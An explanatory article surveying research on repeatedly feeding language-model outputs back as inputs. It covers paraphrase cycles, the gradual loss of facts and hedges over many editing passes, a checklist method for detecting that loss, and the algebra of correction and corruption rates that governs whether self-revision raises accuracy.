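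They explain the cycles by *invertibility*, meaning that a task lets the model return to its previous input. If B is a paraphrase of A, A is also a paraphrase of B, so a model that has turned A into B can turn B back into A and still follow its instructions. The models' probabilities fit this explanation. Over the rounds, each new version became easier to predict from the previous one, and the previous version became almost as easy to predict from the new one.

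Wang and colleagues then tried other tasks they considered invertible. On longer texts, τ was 0.86 for polishing and 0.83 for rewriting in simpler language, compared with 0.80 for paraphrasing. It was 0.87 for translating back and forth between English and Chinese, and 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style. The last two results are weaker evidence of a natural cycle because the researchers alternated between two opposite instructions. Each text was therefore in the same language or style as the version from two rounds earlier, so τ here mostly measures how well a round trip preserved the wording.

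The alternation persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round, and when GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B took turns. It also persisted at temperatures up to 1.5, although the versions differed more. A prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure reduced GPT-4o-mini's τ from 0.80 to 0.67. But the four prompts asked the model to paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish the text, and none gave it the option of leaving the text unchanged.

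### Greedy and sampled decoding

Randomness affects how long a chain keeps producing new versions. Geng and colleagues had four models rephrase the first sentence of each of 450 book summaries, film scripts and news articles 50 times in succession. With greedy decoding, the chains usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few passes. With sampling at temperature 0.7, they produced many more distinct sentences.

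The sentence "We begin with a prologue" shows how much the outcome of repeated revision depends on the model. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", and Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start". With sampling, Qwen was still using the same two sentences after 50 passes, while Llama's sentence grew from five words to 36. By the end, it described the prologue as offering "essential background information" and "laying a solid foundation" for later events. The prompt told the model to preserve the meaning, but neither claim was in the original.

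Geng and colleagues extended the GPT-4o-mini runs to 500 passes to see whether sampled chains eventually settle. In the first 50 passes, the average chain produced a new sentence about every two passes. After that, it produced one about every three to six passes, depending on the type of text. Between passes 451 and 500, at least 66% of the chains for each type of text were still producing new sentences. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer sentences.

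These chains didn't settle into a stable probability distribution either. Geng and colleagues estimated each chain's transition matrix from its first half and used it to predict how often each sentence would appear in the second half. These predictions were slightly worse than ones that assumed the frequencies from the first half would continue.

Longer texts rarely repeat exactly, but parts of them can. When GPT-4o-mini rephrased whole paragraphs, full paragraphs rarely recurred word for word, but the sentence "Suddenly, the ghost appears." appeared 41 times in a run of 50 passes. A test that compares only whole documents would miss this partial repetition.

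Wang and colleagues also used sampling, at a temperature of 0.6, but they generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable one, so their chains were less random than the temperature suggests. This may be one reason they saw such regular alternation, while many of Geng and colleagues' sampled chains kept producing new sentences. The two studies also used different tests, so an approximate cycle can count as strong periodicity in Wang and colleagues' measure even if every version counts as a new sentence in Geng and colleagues' test.

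### Whether the prompt lets the text stay the same

The prompts may explain much of the difference between the abstracts and the paraphrases. Wu and colleagues allowed GPT-5.5 to return a good sentence unchanged, whereas paraphrasing a sentence requires changing it.

If a model follows an instruction to change every text it receives, then f(x) ≠ x for every x, and the operator has no fixed points. If the operator is also deterministic and the length of its output is limited, it has finitely many possible outputs, so the chain must eventually return to an earlier version and enter a cycle of at least two versions. The number of possible texts is enormous, though, so this argument doesn't explain why cycles appear after only a few passes. For that to happen, the model's revisions must also tend strongly toward a small number of wordings.

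To see how these two conditions work together, suppose a model can produce three good wordings of a sentence and ranks A above B and B above C. If it may return its input, it will move to A and stay there. If each version must differ from the one before, it will alternate between A and B. If each version must differ from the previous two, it will rotate through A, B and C. Wang and colleagues tested the last case by giving the model the two latest versions, and the chains shifted to a cycle of three.

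Translation fits the explanation too. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly translate "We begin with a prologue" into French and back. They got the same English sentence in all four rounds shown in the paper, even though they sampled at temperature 0.7. A faithful translation doesn't have to differ from the original English, so the sentence can be a fixed point.

Polishing is a harder test of this explanation because Wang and colleagues' prompt, "Please polish the following text", neither requires a change nor explicitly allows the model to leave the text alone. Polished texts alternated about as strongly as paraphrased ones. The explanation can account for this if the model treats "polish" as an instruction to change something, as it often does with "improve". But the studies also differed in their models, texts and randomness, and neither used both prompts under the same conditions.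 A direct test would be to rerun Wu and colleagues' experiment, removing only the lines that discourage unnecessary changes.

Research on code suggests that letting a model stop revising doesn't always keep it from cycling. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in C++ programs without seeing earlier versions. One prompt had the model rewrite the whole program. The other had it replace a few lines to fix only the most important bug, or answer "None" if it found no bugs. At temperature 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell into cycles more often, and into longer ones, with the prompt that allowed "None".

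In one of these cycles, the model removed a "+ 1" from a calculation and put it back on the next pass, describing both edits as bug fixes. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, so whether the final program worked depended on whether the number of passes was odd or even.

Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model often has one preferred way to write a program. It can switch to that version at once when it rewrites the whole file, but when it replaces only a few lines, it has to work with someone else's design and may mistake an unfamiliar approach for a bug. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the "None" option, because the prompts also differed in how much the model could change at a time.

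Telling a model it may stop helps only if the model judges that nothing needs fixing. In Qwen2.5-7B, Wang-Lin and colleagues found a direction in the activations associated with judging code to be buggy. Shifting the activations the opposite way stopped all edits, which preserved the correct programs but left the incorrect ones broken.

Sometimes the program stayed the same even though the model had tried to fix a bug. The model described a bug but supplied a replacement identical to the original code, or it tried to replace lines that weren't in the program. In a log that records only whether the text changed, these failures would look like fixed points.

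Explicit permission to make no changes may not always be necessary. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 by repeating the request "Refactor this code for improved readability" five times. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) summarizes the result as a phase of large changes followed by increasingly similar versions, although some prompts made the code alternate between a few variants. A model may be able to recognize when code is readable enough, whereas a request for a paraphrase asks for new wording every time.

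Gurkan and colleagues also show that asking a model for changes doesn't guarantee variety. They asked models to mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid program, whether or not it worked better. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations led to a program structure that had already appeared. Most of the variation came from small substitutions within the same structures, such as turning left instead of right. A conventional method that replaced random parts of the programs didn't converge in a comparable way, so a shortage of possible programs can't explain the repetition.

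Whether a prompt permits or demands change accounts well for the paraphrases, the round-trip translation and the cycle of three. It doesn't explain why polishing produced cycles while repeated refactoring mostly settled, or why cycles were more common when a model could report that there were no bugs.

### Smaller changes without better answers

A model's edits can get smaller without its answers improving. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash revise their own answers over ten iterations, on tasks that included arithmetic, code and explanations. In the half of the 144 revision chains that received no outside help, the average edit size fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two iterations to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed level or fell slightly.

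DeVilling concludes that models can't make real progress by revising their own answers without outside evidence. The experiment is too limited to support such a broad claim, because it used three small models from 2024 and only one temperature, 0.7. The claim also conflicts with the Gemma 3 27B trivia experiment, where a second look raised accuracy without outside evidence.

Many of the chains hadn't settled, either. The average edit over three iterations eventually stayed below 0.05 in only nine of GPT-4o-mini's 24 unaided chains. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still making edits of 0.167 in the sixth and seventh iterations, far larger than GPT-5.5's edits to the abstracts at the same stage.

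In the other half of the chains, DeVilling added one outside check, such as a calculation or a factual lookup, at the third iteration. The average edit was 28% larger at the fourth iteration than at the second. But adding new material to the input naturally changes the text, so a larger edit doesn't show that the answer improved. Accuracy needs to be measured separately from edit distance, because a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one.

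### Separating the model from the loop

The results of these experiments, such as GPT-5.5 settling after 2.6 passes, depend on the prompt, the texts and the way each output becomes the next input, as well as on the model. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) warns that an apparently stable group of versions may result from the sampling or the prompt template.

*What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes an experiment that arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaced each one with a token that a model predicted from its neighbours. As the temperature fell, the ring appeared to freeze abruptly at a critical temperature between 0.434 and 0.439. The result was precise and reproducible, and for four months Zúñiga mistook it for a property of language models.

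The sudden freezing turned out to be a property of the experiment. Given only two neighbouring tokens, the model often predicted a line break, and line breaks gradually took over the ring of tokens. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, adding a single start-of-text marker to the input reduced the most common token's share of the ring from 74% to 24% at the lowest temperature. A version of the experiment built for models that predict missing words from the text on both sides showed no sudden freezing.

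Vera Zúñiga proposes a test: change the loop while keeping the model the same, then change the model while keeping the loop the same. If a result changes only when the loop does, it is due to the loop. Some measurements in the ring experiment did change with the model, so such experiments can still be informative. It is an open question whether the convergence speed of ordinary refinement loops would also change with the model. Wu and colleagues' rate of k = 0.923, for instance, comes from one model, one prompt and one kind of text.

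Even this test may not cleanly separate the prompt's effect from the model's, because the same prompt can affect models in opposite ways. In a second study, *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) had six small models repeatedly predict the most likely next token from the last two. Zúñiga started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and counted how many starts ended at a fixed point, then put the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents in front of the input.

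| Model | Share reaching a fixed point without the fragment | With the fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | 21% | 98% |
| Minerva-3B-base | 33% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M | 43% | 2% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 51% | 0% |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 56% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 57% | 1% |

Neither the length or content of the added text nor the type of model explained the direction of the change. The share for Qwen1.5-1.8B fell to 0% with the first fragment but rose with a different one.

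This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who alternated between models and concluded that different models are drawn toward the same wordings, but the experiments measured very different things. Wang and colleagues' models were instructed to paraphrase whole texts, while Vera Zúñiga's continued two-token fragments with no task. When Vera Zúñiga's models were given the last 16 tokens, four of the six no longer had any measurable fixed points. We therefore can't predict from this result how a model will revise an essay, but it is a good reason to trace a few chains again after switching models, even with the same prompt.

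## What many passes do to facts, hedges and details

A text can read better after every pass while its content gets worse. A model can improve clumsy wording on any pass, but if each pass sees only the previous output, the model usually can't restore a fact that an earlier pass dropped, such as last month's budget figure or a detail of one patient's X-ray.

Even a single pass can do this kind of damage. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready". When asked for grammar edits, Claude Haiku changed the first phrase to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". This reversed the comparison, so it no longer supports the conclusion. The model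 also had an expert's comments on the draft, which may have encouraged it to rewrite more than the grammar.

### Why comparing neighbouring versions hides the damage

Suppose a draft contains the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in some patients." The first pass shortens this to "The drug may reduce patients' pain", the second changes "may reduce" to "appears to reduce", and the third writes "The drug reduces patients' pain." Each edit looks like a small improvement in style, but together they turn a possible benefit for some patients into an established benefit for patients in general.

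Comparing the third and fourth versions wouldn't reveal that "some" is missing, because neither contains it. When comparing consecutive versions, a reviewer can see a lost detail only at the step where it disappears, and one who overlooks it there won't see it in later comparisons. Small edits late in a chain of revisions don't show that the important details survived, since the wording may converge (see "Where repeated revision leads") after those details have gone.

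### How small losses accumulate

Suppose each pass loses 1% of the remaining details and no later pass restores them. The share of the original details left after n passes is 0.99ⁿ. After 20 passes, this is about 0.82, so the text has lost about 18% of its details.

If a text has 26 details and each has a 1% chance of disappearing on any pass, a single pass over the full text has a 77% chance of keeping them all. Over 20 passes, however, the text loses 4.7 details on average, and the chance that all 26 survive is about 0.5%.

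The same average can also come from rare, large failures. If each pass has a 5% chance of destroying a fifth of the remaining content and otherwise does no harm, the average loss is again 1% per pass and 18% after 20. But 36% of texts are still undamaged after 20 passes, while the rest have lost at least a fifth of their content. Someone who checked only one or two texts could easily conclude that the process was safe.

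### Twenty edits to a working document

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs and found that rare, large failures caused most of the damage. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography, and wrote pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, one instruction asked a model to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the other asked it to merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger.

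Each simulation chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The model made each edit in a new call, with no record of earlier edits. After each round trip, software broke the document into parts and scored how well they matched the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g would lower the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg would not.

The table shows average scores out of 100. By default, the input also included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the model didn't need for the edit.

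| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4 without the irrelevant documents | 94.7 | 83.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three strongest models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. The irrelevant documents lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after 20. Scores also fell more on longer documents. In a separate test, GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

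Scores after two edits were a poor guide to scores after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1), but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. Compounding the loss from the first round trip can also mislead. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% on its first round trip, and ten independent losses of that size would have left it with a score of about 56, but it scored 71.5.

Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits for four GPT models. The losses slowed but never levelled off. GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 edits to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100.

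These averages make the decline look smoother than it was. About 81% of GPT-5.4's losses came from round trips in which it lost at least ten points. By the 20th edit, 55% of its runs had included at least one such failure. Stronger models had fewer of these failures and tended to have them later.

The edits differed from step to step, so the experiment measured accumulated damage in delegated editing, not the effect of repeating one prompt. When Laban and colleagues repeated a single pair of instructions ten times, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% of the content, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied on the same documents. But even that test alternated between two opposite instructions, and the round-trip method can't test a request such as "improve the writing style" because it has no exact opposite. The 25% loss is therefore not an estimate of what an essay would lose over 20 requests to improve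 it.

Results also varied by document type. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but models generally did worse on ordinary prose than on structured files. Newer models probably do better overall, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

### When "may" becomes "is"

Hedges such as "may", "suggests" and "possibly" are easy to lose because a sentence often sounds better without them. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports. In one example, a report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented COPD as the cause.

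Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the original or the rewritten sentence sounded more certain. It compared each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. Its judgments matched the average human judgment somewhat better than a typical annotator's did. But annotators often disagreed with each other about certainty, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

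In single rewrites, most of the five main models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues then had the models paraphrase their own output five times and compared every version with the original.

- For scientific findings, most of the change happened on the first pass. The shares of sentences that sounded more or less certain than the original then levelled off.
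- For X-ray reports, the share that sounded more certain kept rising. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it went from 20% after one pass to 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat.

The medical effect accumulated more slowly than independent changes would have, perhaps because some sentences are much more vulnerable than others. If each pass had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences not yet affected, the share affected after five passes would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The X-ray sentences also contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, which gave the models more hedges to weaken. Belem and colleagues suggest this might explain the difference between the two fields, but they didn't test it.

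Rewriting a scientific finding as a news story changed its certainty more often than paraphrasing did. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, news rewriting changed the certainty of about 75% of sentences. The repeated runs used only paraphrasing, so it is unclear whether the changes from news rewriting would also level off after one pass.

Setting the temperature to 0 made the problem worse, mostly by making more sentences sound certain. Larger models weren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the X-ray sentences it paraphrased, compared with 29.1% for Haiku 4.5. Telling models to preserve meaning and certainty and avoid unsupported content reduced the rate for scientific paraphrases from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases about equally common, which removes the overall bias but still leaves individual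 sentences with changed certainty.

### A news story after 100 relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a much longer chain. They wrote a 195-word news story about a plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. Gemini 3 Flash then passed the story on 100 times, seeing only the previous version each time, and they repeated the whole chain 100 times.

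On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. The number had fallen to around nine after 20 passes and barely changed afterwards. A steady loss of 1.1% per pass would have produced the same total, but would have left about 21 details at that point. The city's name always survived. Hedges and claims, such as a councilman's warning that costs were "likely to increase", disappeared fastest, with a half-life of one pass.

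The researchers told the model to share "the important parts" of the story with the next AI agent, which invites shortening. The story shrank to about 50 words, and even one careful summary of that length would have lost many details. The experiment therefore doesn't show that asking a model to improve a story would remove two-thirds of its facts. But it does show that a later pass can recover little of what was lost, since the average number of details only rose from 8.7 to 8.8 when the researchers asked the model to present the final version to a human reader.

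Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested human readers on original and relayed texts, with about 200 participants for each kind of text. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, while readers of the relayed version answered 42% correctly. Most readers of the relayed version still knew the project's cost, but only 2% knew how many jobs it would create and 1% could identify the councilman who opposed it.

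Readers found the relayed versions of texts about artificial sweeteners more credible, with ratings on a seven-point scale rising from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. They also found the relayed texts more convincing and the confidence of their wording more appropriate. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relaying makes texts seem more polished and credible but convey facts less well.

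However, the study didn't measure both effects on the same text. Readers answered factual questions about the library story and rated the credibility of the sweetener texts. Readers of the relayed library story also rated it as less informative, which suggests they noticed that something was missing.

The higher credibility ratings may partly reflect a more normal tone. In the relay experiment, ten texts about sweeteners ranged from extremely hesitant to absurdly certain, with the most certain using phrases such as "mathematical fact". After 100 passes, nearly all of them expressed moderate confidence. The hesitant texts had become more assertive, as in Belem and colleagues' study, but the overconfident ones had become less so. Removing an exaggerated claim improves a text, so a useful check has to record what changed as well as how much.

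### Checking against the first version

The most practical safeguard is to list the facts, figures and hedges in the first version before revising it, then check every later version against that list. This takes no more comparisons than checking each version against the previous one, and every check will reveal a missing detail until someone restores it or decides to leave it out.

Each entry on the list should be a complete claim rather than a set of keywords, because a sentence can keep all its important words and still change its meaning. *When Less is More* (2026), which examines how models compress text, gives the example of "The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin" becoming "Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny."

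| First version | Possible later version | What the entry should record |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe needs 200 g of butter. | The recipe needs 800 g of butter. | The figure, its unit and what it measures |
| A councilman said the budget was likely to increase. | The budget will increase. | The speaker and the hedge |
| The perks do not outweigh the cons. | The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. | The direction of the comparison |
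| The dwarves are funny, except maybe Thorin. | Except for the dwarves, Thorin is funny. | What the exception applies to |

After each pass, the reviewer marks every entry as kept, changed or missing. New claims need a separate list because revision can also add material. For example, vague prompts can make code grow (see "Choosing the refinement prompt and the source of feedback").

It also helps to record separately whether a claim appears and whether the text endorses it. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had models write articles from a mixture of true and false accounts. When the models' earlier articles replaced outside material in the input, the share of new articles containing a complete false claim rose by 7.29 percentage points, but the share explicitly endorsing it fell by 8.33 points. A reviewer who checked only for endorsement would have seen an improvement.

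A simple search can find many missing names and figures, but someone usually has to read the two sentences side by side to check hedges and comparisons. Overall similarity scores are a poor substitute for these checks. The relayed library stories lost two-thirds of the marked details but still scored 0.78 for similarity to the original. Laban and colleagues found that AI judges and similarity scores based on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) tended to rate damaged documents too highly.

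Length is also an unreliable sign of damage. In Laban and colleagues' test, missing content accounted for only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Most of the rest came from content that was still there but wrong.

A general check can also miss the loss of fine details. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased clinical notes five times. Software trained on the rephrased notes predicted hospital readmission about as well as before, but was worse at assigning the notes' detailed diagnosis codes.

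A changed entry may correct an error in the first version, so the reviewer should check it against the original source. If the change is correct, the reviewer should update the list so that later passes don't undo it. If the change is a mistake, the reviewer should copy the detail back from the first version, since the model may no longer have it in its input.

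## Working out whether a second pass raises or lowers accuracy

A second pass raises accuracy if it corrects more answers than it spoils. That depends partly on how well the model spots its mistakes and partly on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Because starting accuracy matters, the same pass can raise accuracy on a difficult test and lower it on an easy one.

### Four possible outcomes

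Suppose someone grades a model's answers to the same questions before and after a second pass. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that the pass makes right. The *corruption rate*, γ, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Let p₀ be the accuracy before the pass. Every question falls into one of four groups.

| Before | After | Share of all questions | Out of 1,000, if p₀ = 0.90, c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05 |
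|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | p₀(1 − γ) | 855 |
| Right | Wrong | p₀γ | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − p₀)c | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − p₀)(1 − c) | 70 |

Adding the two groups that end up right gives the new accuracy:

p₁ = p₀(1 − γ) + (1 − p₀)c

Subtracting p₀ gives the change:

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is bookkeeping rather than a theory about models, so it holds exactly for any set of marked answers.

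In the table, the model fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils only 5% of its right ones, but accuracy still falls from 0.90 to 0.885 because it started with nine right answers for every wrong one. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 0.60, the second pass fixes 120 of 400 wrong answers and spoils 30 of 600 right ones, so accuracy rises to 0.69.

The pass helps if (1 − p₀)c is greater than p₀γ, which rearranges to the break-even condition:

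c > γ · p₀/(1 − p₀)

The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that it rises steeply, from 3 at an accuracy of 0.75 to 19 at 0.95. At 0.95, a pass that spoils more than 1/19 (5.3%) of the right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every mistake (c = 1).

A second pass can fix a large share of a model's mistakes and also spoil a large share of its right answers. In one of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again after seeing worked solutions by Mistral, another open model. It fixed 32 of its 81 mistakes but spoiled 114 of its 419 right answers, so its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. When the models swapped roles, Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 mistakes and spoiled only 10 of its 173 right answers, so its accuracy rose from 0.346 to 0.852.

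The rates also depend on what else is in the input. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. With extra material from Mistral added to the same request, it broke 100. A correction or corruption rate measured with one combination of model, prompt, input and questions therefore may not hold for another.

### The same rates under other names

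Several papers use these two rates under different names. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) calls them the error correction rate and the error introduction rate, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) calls them recovery and harm. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidence level" for the share of right answers that stay right after a pass, which equals 1 − γ and is unrelated to how confident the model claims to be. *MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) mostly use symbols rather than names.

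| Source | Name for c | Name for γ |
|---|---|---|
| Reitich | Correction rate, c | Corruption rate, γ |
| Liu and Meng | Error correction rate, ECR | Error introduction rate, EIR |
| Zhang | RecoveryRate | HarmRate |
| Yang and colleagues | Critique score, CS | 1 − confidence level, or 1 − CL |
| Wang and colleagues | b | a |
| *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* | p_IC | p_CI |

Papers can also use similar names for different quantities. *Return or Revise?* (2026), which studies answers revised with the help of retrieved documents, reports a repair rate of 15.04% and a harm rate of 4.18% in one set-up. Accuracy rose from 47.40% to 58.25%, which matches 15.04 − 4.18 apart from rounding, so both rates must be shares of all questions. Dividing them by the shares of questions initially answered wrong and right gives c = 15.04/52.60, or 28.6%, and γ = 4.18/47.40, or 8.8%. Putting the published rates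 straight into the identity would give a gain of about six points instead of eleven.

### What before-and-after totals leave out

Many studies report only the accuracy before and after a pass. These figures give the difference between the number of corrections and corruptions, but not how many of each there were.

Early papers reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains came from *oracle stopping*, in which researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

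"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports a test of GPT-4 on 200 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model got 191 right at first, 183 after reviewing its answers and trying again, and 178 after a second round. It got 195 with oracle stopping, which uses the correct answers to end revision once the model's answer is right. A deployed system can't use this method because it doesn't have the correct answers.

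The fall from 191 to 183 means GPT-4 spoiled eight more answers than it fixed. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so Reitich works out that it fixed between 0 and 9 and spoiled between 8 and 17. The corruption rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the correction rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. Oracle stopping leaves right answers alone, so γ is 0 and the rise from 191 to 195 must come from exactly four corrections.

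GPT-4's rates are a poor guide to current models, but small losses still occur. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured accuracy on the MalAlgoQA test, averaged over five runs. A second pass lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 96.78% to 96.36% and GPT-5.2's from 84.21% to 83.14%. GPT-5-mini's drop is about as large as the variation between runs, while GPT-5.2's is larger than that variation. GPT-5-mini began with 30 right answers for every wrong one, so its correction rate would have had to be 30 times its corruption rate to keep its accuracy from falling.

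### Repeating the pass

If c and γ stay the same from one pass to the next, the identity also gives the accuracy after any number of passes. Let pₜ be the accuracy after t passes. Then

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − γ) + (1 − pₜ)c = c + (1 − c − γ)pₜ

Unless both rates are 0, there is exactly one accuracy that a pass leaves unchanged. Setting pₜ₊₁ and pₜ both equal to L and solving gives

L = c/(c + γ)

This is the *long-run accuracy*. Subtracting L from both sides of the recurrence gives

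pₜ₊₁ − L = (1 − c − γ)(pₜ − L)

Each pass therefore multiplies the distance from L by 1 − c − γ, and after t passes

pₜ = L + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(p₀ − L)

Yang and colleagues derive this formula, writing Upp for L and α for 1 − c − γ. In the earlier example, L is 0.30/0.35, or 0.857. Each pass leaves 65% of the remaining distance to L.

| Passes | Starting at 0.90 | Starting at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
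| 1 | 0.885 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.749 |
| 3 | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.862 | 0.827 |
| 10 | 0.858 | 0.854 |

The change in a single pass is

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = (c + γ)(L − pₜ)

Since c + γ is positive, a pass raises accuracy when the current accuracy is below L and lowers it when the current accuracy is above L, which restates the break-even condition. When researchers challenged Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers, it corrected 12.5% of the wrong ones and abandoned 42% of the right ones. At those rates, L is 0.125/0.545, so the challenge could have raised accuracy only if fewer than 23% of the answers had been right at the start.

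L is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for a model whose accuracy starts below it. If accuracy starts above L, it falls towards L. Accuracy can therefore keep falling under a repeated prompt such as "Think again" even if the model is no worse at revising in the ninth round than in the first.

Long-run accuracy L depends only on the ratio of c to γ, and it is above one half whenever c is greater than γ. How quickly accuracy approaches L depends on their sum. If c were 0.03 and γ were 0.005, accuracy would still approach 0.857, but ten passes would only raise it from 0.60 to about 0.68. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* notes that a majority vote over several separate chains can sometimes succeed even when c is smaller than γ, because the right answers all agree while the wrong ones differ from each other.

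Even after accuracy has settled at 0.857, the example model still corrects about 43 of every 1,000 answers on each pass and changes another 43 from right to wrong.

### When accuracy is idempotent

Accuracy is idempotent if a second pass leaves it where the first pass put it, whatever the starting accuracy. According to the recurrence, the second change in accuracy is always 1 − c − γ times the first. The second change is therefore 0 for every starting accuracy if and only if c + γ = 1 or c and γ are both 0. In the latter case, the first pass doesn't change accuracy either.

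If both rates are 0, the pass may reword answers but never changes whether they are right. If c + γ = 1, then 1 − γ = c, so initially right and initially wrong answers are equally likely to be right after the pass. This happens when a model ignores its earlier answer and makes a fresh attempt. In the earlier example of fresh attempts that are right 80% of the time, c is 0.8 and γ is 0.2, so one pass brings the expected accuracy to 80% from any starting point.

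If c + γ is greater than 1, accuracy overshoots L and then swings back. This requires a wrong answer to be more likely to become right than a right answer is to stay right, which can happen if the prompt pushes the model to switch. GPT-3.5's accuracy may have overshot in this way in Huang and colleagues' tests on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. It fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in the first round, then rose to 41.8% in the second. Constant rates of about c = 0.46 and γ = 0.64 would produce those figures. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant to the question, so the request to review may have biased the model towards choosing a different option.

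### Testing the formula

The one-pass identity is always true, but the formula for repeated passes assumes that c and γ stay constant. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight datasets covering math, code, general knowledge and instruction following. They used a memoryless protocol, giving the model only the question and its latest answer in each round. They estimated c and γ from a single round, then used the formula to predict accuracy over five rounds.

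The predicted curves closely followed the measured ones. For Llama 3 8B, both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. Yang and colleagues also gave this model sets of first answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were right, and accuracy approached the same final value each time. When they used "Are you sure?" as the prompt on GSM8K, accuracy fell towards L, as the formula predicts for a model that starts above it.

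The test has some gaps. Yang and colleagues ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, judged the fit by plotting the two curves together, and used models that are now old. They argue that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because accuracy can't rise past L, but L can be very high if γ is small enough. For example, L is 0.99 when c = 0.30 and γ = 0.003. Their pessimism depends on the rates they measured, which a better model or prompt could change.

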